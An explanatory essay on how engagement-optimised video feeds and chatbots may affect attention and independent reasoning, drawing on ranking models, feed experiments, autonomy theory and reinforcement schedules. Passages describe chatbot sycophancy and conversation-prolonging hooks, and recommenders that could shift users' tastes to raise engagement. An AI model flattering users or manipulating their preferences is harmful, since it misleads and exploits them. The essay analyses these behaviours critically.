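# How engagement-optimised AI systems affect users' attention and independent reasoning

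## What engagement, attention and independent reasoning mean

Engagement-optimised AI systems are products that their makers tune to increase use, as measured by how long people watch, how often they come back and how many messages they send. Video feeds have long worked this way, and critics now say that chatbots do too. They worry that such tuning weakens people's ability to sustain attention and to think a question through for themselves.

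An ordinary evening can raise worries about both attention and independent reasoning. Someone opens a video feed at 9:00 pm, meaning to look for a minute, and puts the phone down at 9:40. They are also wondering whether to buy a £35 discount card that takes a third off train fares, and they plan four trips at £30 each. The calculation is short (a third of £120 is £40, so the card saves £5 after its price), but they ask a chatbot instead, read "yes" and buy the card.

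We know only that forty minutes passed and this person left one sum undone. Before we can claim that technology has ruined their concentration and made them mentally lazy, we need to define some terms.

### Engagement, and why companies want it

Engagement is recorded use of a product, such as watch time, clicks, messages sent or return visits. These records don't show whether the user was pleased, learned anything or would do it again. Engagement optimisation means choosing content, design or model behaviour because it raises measured engagement. Repairing a slow search box may increase visits, but it counts as engagement optimisation only if the developer kept the repair because it increased visits.

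Short-form video shows how closely engagement can be tied to advertising revenue. The format serves clips lasting from seconds to a few minutes, one after another, in a swipeable feed. *Explaining short-form video* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a recommender system (software that predicts a user's responses to items and orders the items accordingly) ranks these clips by signals such as watch time, replays, shares and skips. Each swipe adds another signal. Ads appear between clips in the same full-screen frame, so continued swiping gives the platform more opportunities to sell ads.

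In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that revenue depends on delivering engaging experiences and on making money from that engagement. Ads brought in $59.4 billion of the quarter's $60.8 billion in revenue. Time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year, and Li credited most of the growth to better recommendations in the main feed and in Reels, Instagram's short-form video service. She also called time spent a strong indicator that the system was matching people with the right content. That inference relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Our viewer, who wanted a minute and stayed for forty, challenges that assumption. A log of watch time records the forty minutes but not the viewer's endorsed preference, which is what they want on reflection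 and may be quite different.

Subscriptions weaken the link between time spent and revenue but don't remove it. Under a flat fee, a long and pointless chatbot conversation uses the company's computing power and earns it nothing extra. But a subscriber who stays away for a month has little reason to renew, so the company still wants people to use the chatbot regularly, even if not for long. Competition also gives companies a reason to keep people engaged. Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues in DW's *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026) that if TikTok does not take up a person's time, Facebook, Instagram or some other platform will. A company that adds a stopping point on its own may therefore lose users to a rival, which would hurt the company and might not help the users.

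Chatbot companies are starting to have the advertising incentive too. In its January 2026 principles for ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Reece (2026), in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, is somewhat doubtful, because once ads bring in money, it is hard not to optimise for more of them. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, offers the cynical reading that OpenAI optimises for retention instead. The promise covers only time spent, so it permits this, although return visits are also a form of engagement. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. Most users pay nothing. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying a Bloomberg story of December 2026, reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom just over 100 million pay. All this gives OpenAI a reason to tune its answers to keep people talking,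 but doesn't prove that it does.

### How many people use feeds and chatbots

In 2026, 57% of UK adults watched short-form video at least once a day and 39% did so several times a day, according to YouGov. YouGov counted any video under ten minutes as short, so these figures cover much more than swipeable clips. *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that home viewing of video-sharing platforms averaged 51 minutes per person per day in 2025, up from 43 in 2022 but no higher than in 2024. YouTube accounted for 41 of those minutes, and people watched nearly half of that on a television set. The 51 minutes include videos of every length, so they don't measure how long people spend swiping. Children aged 8 to 14 spent almost three hours a day online, including about 48 minutes on YouTube, and 58% of them used TikTok, according to Ofcom's *From apps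 to AI search* (2025).

The best recent American figures on chatbot use come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), for which the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February. About half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily, including 4% who said they used them almost constantly. Daily use varied widely by age, from 34% of people aged 30 to 49 to 7% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026). In Britain, Ofcom research reported in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. About a third of the children who used chatbots did so every day, and more than half used them for homework or hobbies.

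People use feeds and chatbots differently. Gottfried and colleagues found that the most common uses of chatbots were looking up information and doing tasks at work, while one in ten adults used them for emotional support. So the arguments against feeds are mostly about attention and those against chatbots mostly about reasoning, though each product could plausibly affect both.

### Attention is more than one ability

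Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on one task over time, as a proofreader must when checking a long document. Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back an automatic or tempting response, such as reaching for a phone that has just buzzed. Psychologists distinguish both from working memory, which holds a small amount of information in mind while a person uses it, such as the figure £120 while dividing it by three. These abilities depend on one another, but a failure in one can look like a failure in another. Someone who loses track of a long paragraph may have drifted off, glanced at a message, or forgotten the beginning before reaching the end. Researchers use different tests for each ability, and a lower score on one does not show that the others have declined.

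How long a person concentrates depends on the task, their tiredness, their interest and what else is within reach, so "attention span" is not a fixed number of minutes. A student who abandons a textbook after five minutes may sit through a three-hour film. When people say their attention span has shrunk, they may mean that they are less able to concentrate, or that they are less willing to now that they always have something more entertaining on their phone. Only the first is a loss of capacity, though either could lead someone to leave a book half-read.

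The forty minutes on the feed are poor evidence of weak sustained attention, because a feed changes subject every few seconds and takes little sustained attention to watch. If any ability failed, it was more likely inhibitory control, since the viewer had meant to stop. Even that is uncertain, because the same self-control may be enough for an evening of television, where programmes end, but not for a feed that continues indefinitely.

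### What counts as reasoning independently

Independent reasoning is working through a question and judging the answer oneself, whether or not help is available. A person can lose some parts of this ability and keep others. The train card illustrates these parts.

To reason independently, a person first has to notice that they could work out the answer themselves, and make an attempt. They have to persist when the attempt gets tedious or goes wrong. They also have to check their answer, for example by finding out whether the card works at rush hour. If it doesn't, and one of the four trips leaves at eight in the morning, the discount applies to only £90 of fares and saves £30, which is less than the card costs. The person should then change their mind for that reason. If they dropped the idea because a friend sounded confident, they would reach the same decision without reasoning.

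Independent reasoning does not require working without help. People have long used cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool or another person, as when they write a shopping list. Someone who gives the arithmetic to a chatbot but thinks to ask about rush hour has still done the most important part of the reasoning. Our buyer did none of it. Whether the buyer could have done it is a question of unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task after the tool has been taken away, and we can infer almost nothing about that from one evening's shortcut. Even a good unaided score would not fully show that a person reasons independently, because someone may be able to check an answer and never bother to.

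### Two accounts of autonomy

Even if the chatbot was right and the clips were funny, one might feel that the evening was not quite the person's own. Philosophers have developed this complaint in two ways.

Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. If they take the drug anyway, they act on a desire they disown, and for Frankfurt that makes the will unfree. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of one's deeper values. On this approach, we should ask whether our viewer, at twenty to ten, stands by having stayed. If they do, it is hard to say what they lost. The standard objection is that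 endorsement has causes too. Years of nightly scrolling may shape the standards by which a person judges the scrolling, and asking whether they endorse those standards raises the same problem again.

In "Online Manipulation" (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which exploits weak points in a person's decision-making without their awareness. Persuasion differs because it offers people reasons they can weigh, and coercion differs because its victims know what is happening to them. The three argue that digital services make manipulation easier because companies can learn each user's weak points and adjust what that user sees.

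These accounts can disagree about the same user. Someone who knows how a feed works, and stays on it every night against their own better judgement, fails Frankfurt's test although little about the influence is hidden. Someone else may fully endorse a daily talk with a chatbot without knowing that its maker has tuned it to agree with them. They pass Frankfurt's test, at least until they find out, but the influence on them is hidden. Policy documents often combine the two ideas. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, defines dark patterns as deceptive and manipulative design features that put engagement ahead of users' well-being. It is unclear whether that definition covers features that are bad for users but deceive nobody.

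### Lost time, after-effects and lasting loss

Public arguments about engagement-optimised AI systems often combine three different claims. The first is that these systems take up time people would rather have spent otherwise. The second is that they leave people distracted, or less inclined to make an effort, for minutes or hours afterwards. The third, and most serious, is that they reduce people's ability to concentrate or reason, and that this loss persists even after a long break from the product.

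A reader of the DW article could easily confuse time spent scrolling with claims about lasting effects. The article begins with minutes of scrolling that become an hour. Later, the Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke says that endless scrolling desensitises the brain's reward system and makes people lose their ability to enjoy quieter pleasures, which is a claim about lasting change. The article also covers a University of Bayreuth review of 42 studies in which attention difficulties and poorer working memory were recurring themes. But the review's lead author, Marlene Ebster, told DW that the evidence was still insufficient to conclude that short-video platforms cause "brainrot".

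Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing lost time requires usage logs and some way of finding out what people would have preferred. Forty minutes a night comes to about 240 hours a year, which can be a serious loss even if no ability suffers. To show an after-effect, researchers have to test people soon after use and compare them with people who did something else. A lasting loss is much harder to establish, because the deficit has to persist after time away from the product, and because people who already struggle to concentrate may be drawn to feeds. Lost time could lead to lost capacity if the hours would otherwise have gone to reading or practice, but that is a further hypothesis, and a large number of hours doesn't prove it.

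Chatbots raise different worries. Our buyer probably saved a minute by asking one, but they might give up sooner on the next problem that evening, or no longer be able to do such sums after a few years of asking.

### Tuned for engagement, or just useful

A tool can weaken a skill even if nobody designed it to hold the user's interest. Pocket calculators aren't designed to bring people back, but a child who always uses one may get little practice at long division. If the chatbot answers the train-card question correctly in one line and stops, any harm comes from being given the answer. If it goes on to offer "one trick most travellers miss", it has added an engagement hook, something that prolongs the conversation or invites a return without serving the user's request. JCOTS lists conversation prolongation among the chatbot design features associated with emotional harm, along with sycophancy,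 a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Heavy use cannot separate the two cases, since people also return to things that help them. Comparing chatbot users with people who have no chatbot cannot separate them either, because the users receive the ready answers and the hooks together. An informative experiment would compare two versions of one system that can answer the same questions, with only one tuned for engagement. The result matters for choosing a remedy, because removing the hooks would not help a student whose trouble is that answers come too easily, and slowing the answers would make little sense as a remedy for a feed. Evidence of this kind is still scarce for chatbots. JCOTS found little scientific support so far for general causal links between particular design features and the emotional and relational harms it studied.

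## How a feed that maximises engagement can fail the people who use it

Our viewer may have seen a hundred clips in those forty minutes, and a recommender system chose their order. Even if the people who built it only wanted to show good videos, they could still fail.

### How the software ranks two videos

A video service holds far too many clips to compare them all each time someone swipes. A fast, rough program first gathers a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, such as new clips from accounts the viewer follows and clips that people with similar histories finished. A slower model then estimates how likely the viewer is to respond to each candidate in certain ways. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of response, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the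 amplification of divisive content on social media*).

The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by their totals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this weighted sum as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, although a full system often has hundreds of further terms. The paper draws on a workshop of 18 specialists from seven large platforms and several research institutions. The app shows the top clips and records what the viewer does, and engineers use these records to retrain the prediction model.

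Suppose the candidates include a clip of a quarrel on a train and a lesson on baking bread, with these made-up numbers:

| Response | Weight | Probability for the quarrel | Probability for the bread lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Comments | 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Saves for later | 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The quarrel scores 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 1.05 and the bread lesson scores 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.85, so the quarrel comes first. If an engineer doubles the weight on saving to 10, with the same viewer and the same videos, the quarrel rises to 1.10 and the bread lesson to 1.15, so the bread lesson comes first. Any weight above 9 reverses the order in this way.

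The second set of weights may also be meant to maximise engagement, even though it seems to serve the viewer. The engineer may have raised the weight on saving because people who save things come back more often. Participants in the workshop said that responses showing effort or intent, such as bookmarking an item or writing a long comment, tend to matter more for keeping users than quick ones. If that was the engineer's reason, the bread lesson is also in the feed because of engagement optimisation.

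Cunningham and colleagues point out that "maximising engagement" can describe decisions at several levels. A company may set a target for daily users, judge a team over six to twelve months, approve a new feature after a test of a week or two, and choose the weights in its ranking formula. These decisions can conflict. When YouTube began rewarding watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but more users stayed in the long run. Later it demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook tested the opposite change by removing some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were slightly more active than everyone else after a month, but less active after two years.

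So a company that plans for the long term has a commercial reason to drop some of its worst content. This only partly answers the complaint against feeds, because people can also come back every night to something they regret.

### A company that only wants to please

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a company whose only aim is to make users happy. It can't observe happiness, so it watches behaviour and takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

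Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. A reflective self thinks ahead, and also decides whether to open the app in the first place. After each item the impulsive self moves first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Four quantities determine what happens:

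- W is what the user could gain elsewhere in the time that one item takes. It is the cost of staying.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants to be there.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of the content.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self and so carries the user on to the next. They call this moreishness.

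A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self benefits from the feed. Each item has a probability of 1 − q of being the last one it wants, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Whether the impulsive self is hooked makes no difference in this phase, since the user would stay anyway.

The second phase begins once the reflective self has had enough. The user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. There is a probability p of watching one unwanted item, p² of watching a second, p³ of a third, and the sum p + p² + p³ + … comes to p/(1 − p). These items bring the reflective self nothing and cost W each. Adding the two phases gives

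expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

where utility means the total benefit to the reflective self, after subtracting what it could have gained elsewhere. If the second expression is negative, the reflective self foresees this and stays away, so length and utility are both zero.

Take W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The user wants ten items on average and gains half a unit from each. Now let the company make its content more moreish and change nothing else:

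| Moreishness, p | Expected length (items) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the average session by 27% but removes three-quarters of the user's benefit. The company sees engagement improve as p rises to 5/6, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

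The model's users, however, know how much an average visit is worth and never open a feed that would leave them worse off, so the company can at worst reduce their benefit to zero. Real people can misjudge a visit's worth, and they form habits, which the model leaves out, so a feed could leave them worse off.

### Why session length cannot settle the matter

Suppose the average session grows from 10 items to 14. In the table above, this happened because p rose to 0.8, and utility fell from 5 to 1. But the company might instead have found better material, so that the reflective self wanted 14 items and nothing hooked the user afterwards. Then p = 0, q = 13/14 and utility rises from 5 to 7. The average length is the same in both cases. With an A/B test, which shows two versions of the feed to randomly chosen groups, the company could establish that the new version caused the longer sessions,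 but not which of these changes was responsible.

Sessions can also lengthen because the content is less efficient. Someone who needs one short repair video may watch a long series to get the same answer. If the user wants 14 items but each is worth only 1.2, utility falls to 2.8, even if the user never acts on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the best content for engagement differs from the best content for the user, the engaging content is more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both.

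They suggest that the company also run surveys. This can work, but their formulas imply that a company could easily misread the answers. With p = 0.8 in the worked case, a session of nine items leaves the user slightly worse off on average (a utility of about −0.3), while a session of thirty items has an average utility of about 4.4, because the reflective self usually wanted most of a session that long. A survey would therefore find some of the happiest users in the longest sessions, even though moreishness has cut the average benefit from 5 to 1. To discover the harm, the company has to change the feed for a random group and compare that group's answers with everyone else's.

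A feed that maximises engagement can fail even users with no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who look at two recommended items and choose whichever they like best, or neither. The company measures engagement by counting these choices. Most users get more from popular items, and a few love niche ones. If those few are rare enough, the company gets the most engagement by always recommending two popular items. It could instead start with one item of each kind, then recommend only popular items to users who show no taste for niche ones. When the company gives a lot of weight to future engagement, this alternative lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%.

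The difference arises because each choice counts once, whether the user mildly likes the item or adores it. But the size of the gain depends on a generous assumption. If one user in a hundred loves niche items, the model values each of those items at 99 units for that person, compared with 1 for a popular item, and nearly all of the improvement goes to such users. The model explains how a feed can become bland with almost no drop in engagement, but it gives a poor estimate of how much an ordinary viewer loses.

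### What happened when researchers removed the ranking

Researchers know much more about how engagement-maximising feeds affect use than about how they affect welfare. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to one that showed the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there over the three-month study. Cunningham and colleagues, citing this experiment, give the average fall in time as 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

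Other tests had similar results. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent on Facebook had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the experiment ended, so short tests probably understate the effect. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

These experiments randomised real users over long periods, and they leave little doubt that ranking increases use. For someone who spends an hour a day on Facebook, a 20% cut is twelve minutes. The drop alone doesn't show whether those minutes were wasted or enjoyed. People would spend less time on a chronological feed whether it had less to keep them scrolling or fewer posts they cared about.

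Some evidence suggests the chronological feed was worse in one respect. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The default ranking includes quality scores as well as predictions of engagement, and moving to a chronological feed weakens both, so the Meta tests can't isolate the effect of engagement optimisation. They also didn't measure concentration or reasoning. Guess and colleagues looked mainly at political attitudes and knowledge, and found no significant change in political polarisation or in what people knew about politics.

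A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, also measured users' self-reported well-being. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one had a small effect, raising a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (which describe how widely people's scores vary). Well-being did not change significantly, whether people switched to the algorithm or away from it. This is only mild evidence against a large harm because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, changes in ranking seldom affect such broad measures enough for a typical experiment to detect.

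### What people say they want to see

A more sensitive approach is to ask people about particular posts. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The participants then read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

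Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets picked by Twitter's ranking to those from a simple list of recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the list, by 0.18. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. These results fit a rise in moreishness better than a rise in quality. But users rated the tweets one at a time, and a user may like every tweet in a session and still wish the session had been shorter.

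Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook wrote in 2018 that as content gets close to the limit of what the rules allow, people engage with it more on average, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what American social media users aged 18 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted. Participants first spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference.

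In follow-up interviews, 20 participants each arranged a feed from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared each participant's feed with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had originally received. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top, and most participants found them more satisfying. These feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly shuffled feeds did.

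This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers wanted to study how people explain the gap between engagement and stated wishes, so they excluded four people who showed no gap. We therefore can't tell from the study how common the gap is. Unlike a real feed, the engagement-ranked feed was not tailored to the individual reader. Participants were also comparing their own work with someone else's. Each designed a feed for an imaginary young person they had picked, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, so the results reflect what they thought someone else ought to see. People may be stricter with others than with themselves. Four of the 20 participants designed something close to the engagement-ranked feed, and two of them did so on purpose because they were thinking as a social media company would.

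### Whose preferences should count

Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, and the impulsive self's preferences as something that gets in the way. Their formula for utility leaves out the impulsive self's pleasures.

One can object that this is paternalistic, since people may enjoy clips they hadn't planned to watch. In the worked case, raising p from 0 to 0.8 adds four unwanted items, and the reflective self loses four units. If the impulsive self gained one unit of pleasure from each item, the person as a whole lost nothing. The reflective self's preferences may also reflect what seems respectable. People know that a fact-checking article is a more respectable answer than a celebrity quarrel, and their regret the next morning may come more from a parent's disapproval than from their own goals. Economists have usually trusted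 people's choices over their stated preferences partly for such reasons. As Milli and colleagues note, what people say may not predict what they do, and they may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

The main reply is that the user sets the standard. If our viewer had told the app at 9:00 that they wanted to stop after a few minutes, and the app had helped them stop, it would not have imposed an outside idea of the good life on them. The app also has to order the clips somehow, and ranking them by engagement favours the impulsive self over the reflective one whenever the two conflict.

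Moreish content can also benefit the user in this model. Suppose that the content which hooks people is also more enjoyable on reflection, so that v rises from 1.5 towards 2 as p rises from 0 towards 1. With W and q as before, the user's utility peaks at about 6.5, compared with 5 when there is no moreishness. This peak occurs when p is about 0.55 and sessions last around 11 items. The company goes wrong by raising p further, to about 0.9, where sessions last between 19 and 20 items and the user's utility is again zero.

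The reply is strongest when users set their own limits and can lift them again, and weaker when a company has to guess what users would want on reflection. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where five of the seven platforms were already surveying users about individual items. Few people answer these surveys, so companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). A ranking based on such predictions could override what people choose without giving them what they want.

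People's considered preferences may also be one-sided. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each participant by the participant's stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A larger pool of tweets might have included more from civil opponents. Still, giving people the feed they say they want won't necessarily make them better at judging arguments.

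### How far users can steer the feed

Users might be able to avoid the problem by refusing to watch what they don't want more of, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what this would take. In its model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm infers what kind of user someone is from their responses and recommends whatever should produce the most engagement.

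Suppose tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes on average and useful ones for four, but she gets more out of the useful ones. If she always starts whatever appears, the algorithm will keep offering tempting videos because they hold her longer. To change that, she has to accept them less than 40% of the time, so that each one offered yields less than four minutes of viewing on average. But she also gets something out of tempting videos, so each refusal gives up a smaller reward now for better recommendations later. She will think this worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon beyond which users must plan to align the algorithm with their interests, and that users who don't plan that far end up serving its objective instead. Steering is even harder when many other users prefer the tempting material, because they shape what the algorithm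 offers by default.

A small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click that brings no reward, can considerably reduce how far ahead users need to plan. It lets the reflective self register a dislike without refusing as many items. The result is purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that the algorithm has already learned how users behave, and does not estimate how many people plan far enough ahead.

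In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well TikTok's "Not Interested" button works. They ran automated accounts on the mobile app and studied three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account first searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it, then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching every one on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the 200 shown to the cooking account, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness.

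The researchers then copied the viewing histories onto new accounts to test different responses from the same starting point. In a preliminary test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of a feed with no history. In the main experiment, with five runs for each topic, the button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs. So users do have a control that works, but they have to long-press the video or open the "Share" menu to find it.

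After expressing disinterest in a topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept objecting. This happened in 11 of the 15 runs where the account had earlier skipped the videos, and in 5 of the 15 where it had used the button. The accounts were automated and had no considered wishes, so a relapse doesn't in itself show that the feed failed anyone. A person who has changed their mind about cooking would want the feed to respond, but someone trying to give up betting who gives in one evening and watches a few tips would not. Watch time looks the same in both cases, so the feed can't treat the two people differently unless it gives the earlier objection more weight than the later viewing.

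Real users also behave less consistently than these accounts, which rejected every video on one topic and never replaced it with a new interest. Getting more control over a feed takes effort. In *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), 15 people tried a tool for writing their own feeds and found that it took more work than they were used to.

### When the feed changes what people want

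So far we have assumed that users' tastes are fixed. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell dropped that assumption in "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" (2022). A system that plans for long-run engagement can succeed either by learning what a person likes or by changing their tastes so that they are easier to satisfy.

Suppose our viewer enjoys both bread lessons and quarrels, but good bread lessons are scarce and the supply of quarrels is endless. Over a year, a viewer who has come to prefer quarrels will watch more. If the software can try different sequences of clips and optimises for the year's total, it may settle on sequences that shift the viewer's taste towards quarrels, without anyone at the company intending it. Software that optimises only for the next response isn't rewarded for shifting tastes, although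 it may still do it by accident.

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate these shifts before releasing a system. They train a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then penalise recommenders whose predicted shifts stray too far from those the designers consider safe. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement. Because the users were also simulated, the results show that the incentive is possible and that the remedy can work in principle, but not that any existing feed behaves this way.

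It is hard to decide which changes in users' tastes are safe. Schools and friends also change people's tastes, often for the better, and a feed that introduced someone to baking would have benefited them. Asking users whether they endorse the change is open to the objection raised against Dworkin's account of autonomy, because the feed may have shaped the standards they use to judge it.

The nearest field evidence comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic one followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The switchers' views on policy and current events also moved in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For people who began on the algorithmic feed, turning it off had no comparable effect,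 and about 10% followed a conservative account whether they had switched or not. The researchers infer that the algorithm leads people to follow certain accounts, which then stay in their feeds after they turn the algorithm off.

A short break from a ranked feed may therefore not undo its effects, and experiments that only switch the ranking off, as Meta's did, can miss the effects it has already had. It is less clear that anyone's tastes changed, because following an account takes only one tap and many people never get round to unfollowing. The experiment also gives no reason to think that X's software moved people's opinions as a way to make them easier to engage.

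## Variable rewards and the habit of checking

Kleinberg and colleagues' model uses a number to represent how moreish a feed is, but doesn't explain what makes it moreish or why someone reopens an app ten minutes after closing it. A popular explanation is that a feed works like a slot machine. Most swipes bring little of interest, a few bring something the user really enjoys, and the user can't tell which will come next. A reward whose timing or size the user can't predict is called a variable reward. Psychologists were studying such rewards in pigeons long before smartphones existed.

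### What pigeons will do for grain

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner recorded how pigeons peck at a disc when only some pecks bring grain. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did. A schedule is the rule that determines which responses bring the reward. The four basic schedules produce different behaviour:

| Schedule | When the grain comes | Typical behaviour |
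|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After every 20th peck | Fast pecking, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | After a changing number of pecks that averages 20 | Fast, steady pecking with few pauses |
| Fixed interval | For the first peck after a minute has passed | A pause, then faster pecking as the minute runs out |
| Variable interval | For the first peck after a changing wait that averages a minute | Slower, steady pecking |

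A bird that pecks twice as fast gets twice as much grain on a ratio schedule, but very little more on an interval schedule.

When rewards stop altogether, animals eventually stop responding, but those that were rewarded only some of the time carry on for longer than those rewarded every time. *Avian Emotions* describes this effect as ubiquitous and gives examples from many species. *Affective–associative two-process theory* offers one explanation: an animal used to occasional rewards needs more failures to detect the change. A bird that has received grain for every peck can notice the change at its first empty peck. If a bird receives grain on only a quarter of its pecks, a given run of ten pecks has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of bringing nothing even while the schedule is still running, so ten misses don't prove that the grain has stopped.

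*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) mentions two other explanations for persistence. Animals may learn to keep responding while they expect to be frustrated, or they may learn that a run of failures often comes before a reward. Under any of these explanations, persistence need not be compulsive. Someone who swipes through ten dull clips may have correctly learned that a more interesting one eventually comes.

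### From pecking to swiping

Swiping resembles a variable-ratio schedule, because more swipes bring more good clips and the number of swipes between them varies. Refreshing an inbox is closer to a variable-interval schedule, because messages arrive when other people send them and checking twice as often doesn't produce twice as many. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reports that, in animal experiments, habits are harder to produce on variable-ratio schedules than on variable-interval ones. If the same is true of people and phones, checking for messages should become automatic more readily than swiping.

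Notifications and autoplay fit the scheme less well. A notification is a cue that a reward may be waiting. If the app sent one only for messages the user cared about, the user would have little reason to check at other times. If it also announces trivia, the user again can't tell whether opening the app will bring a reward. Autoplay starts the next video without the viewer doing anything, so there is no action to reinforce. It keeps people watching by removing a point at which they might have stopped.

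Some designers have deliberately drawn on this research. *Citizens Versus the Internet* notes that Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, has acknowledged that the research inspired the app's algorithms.

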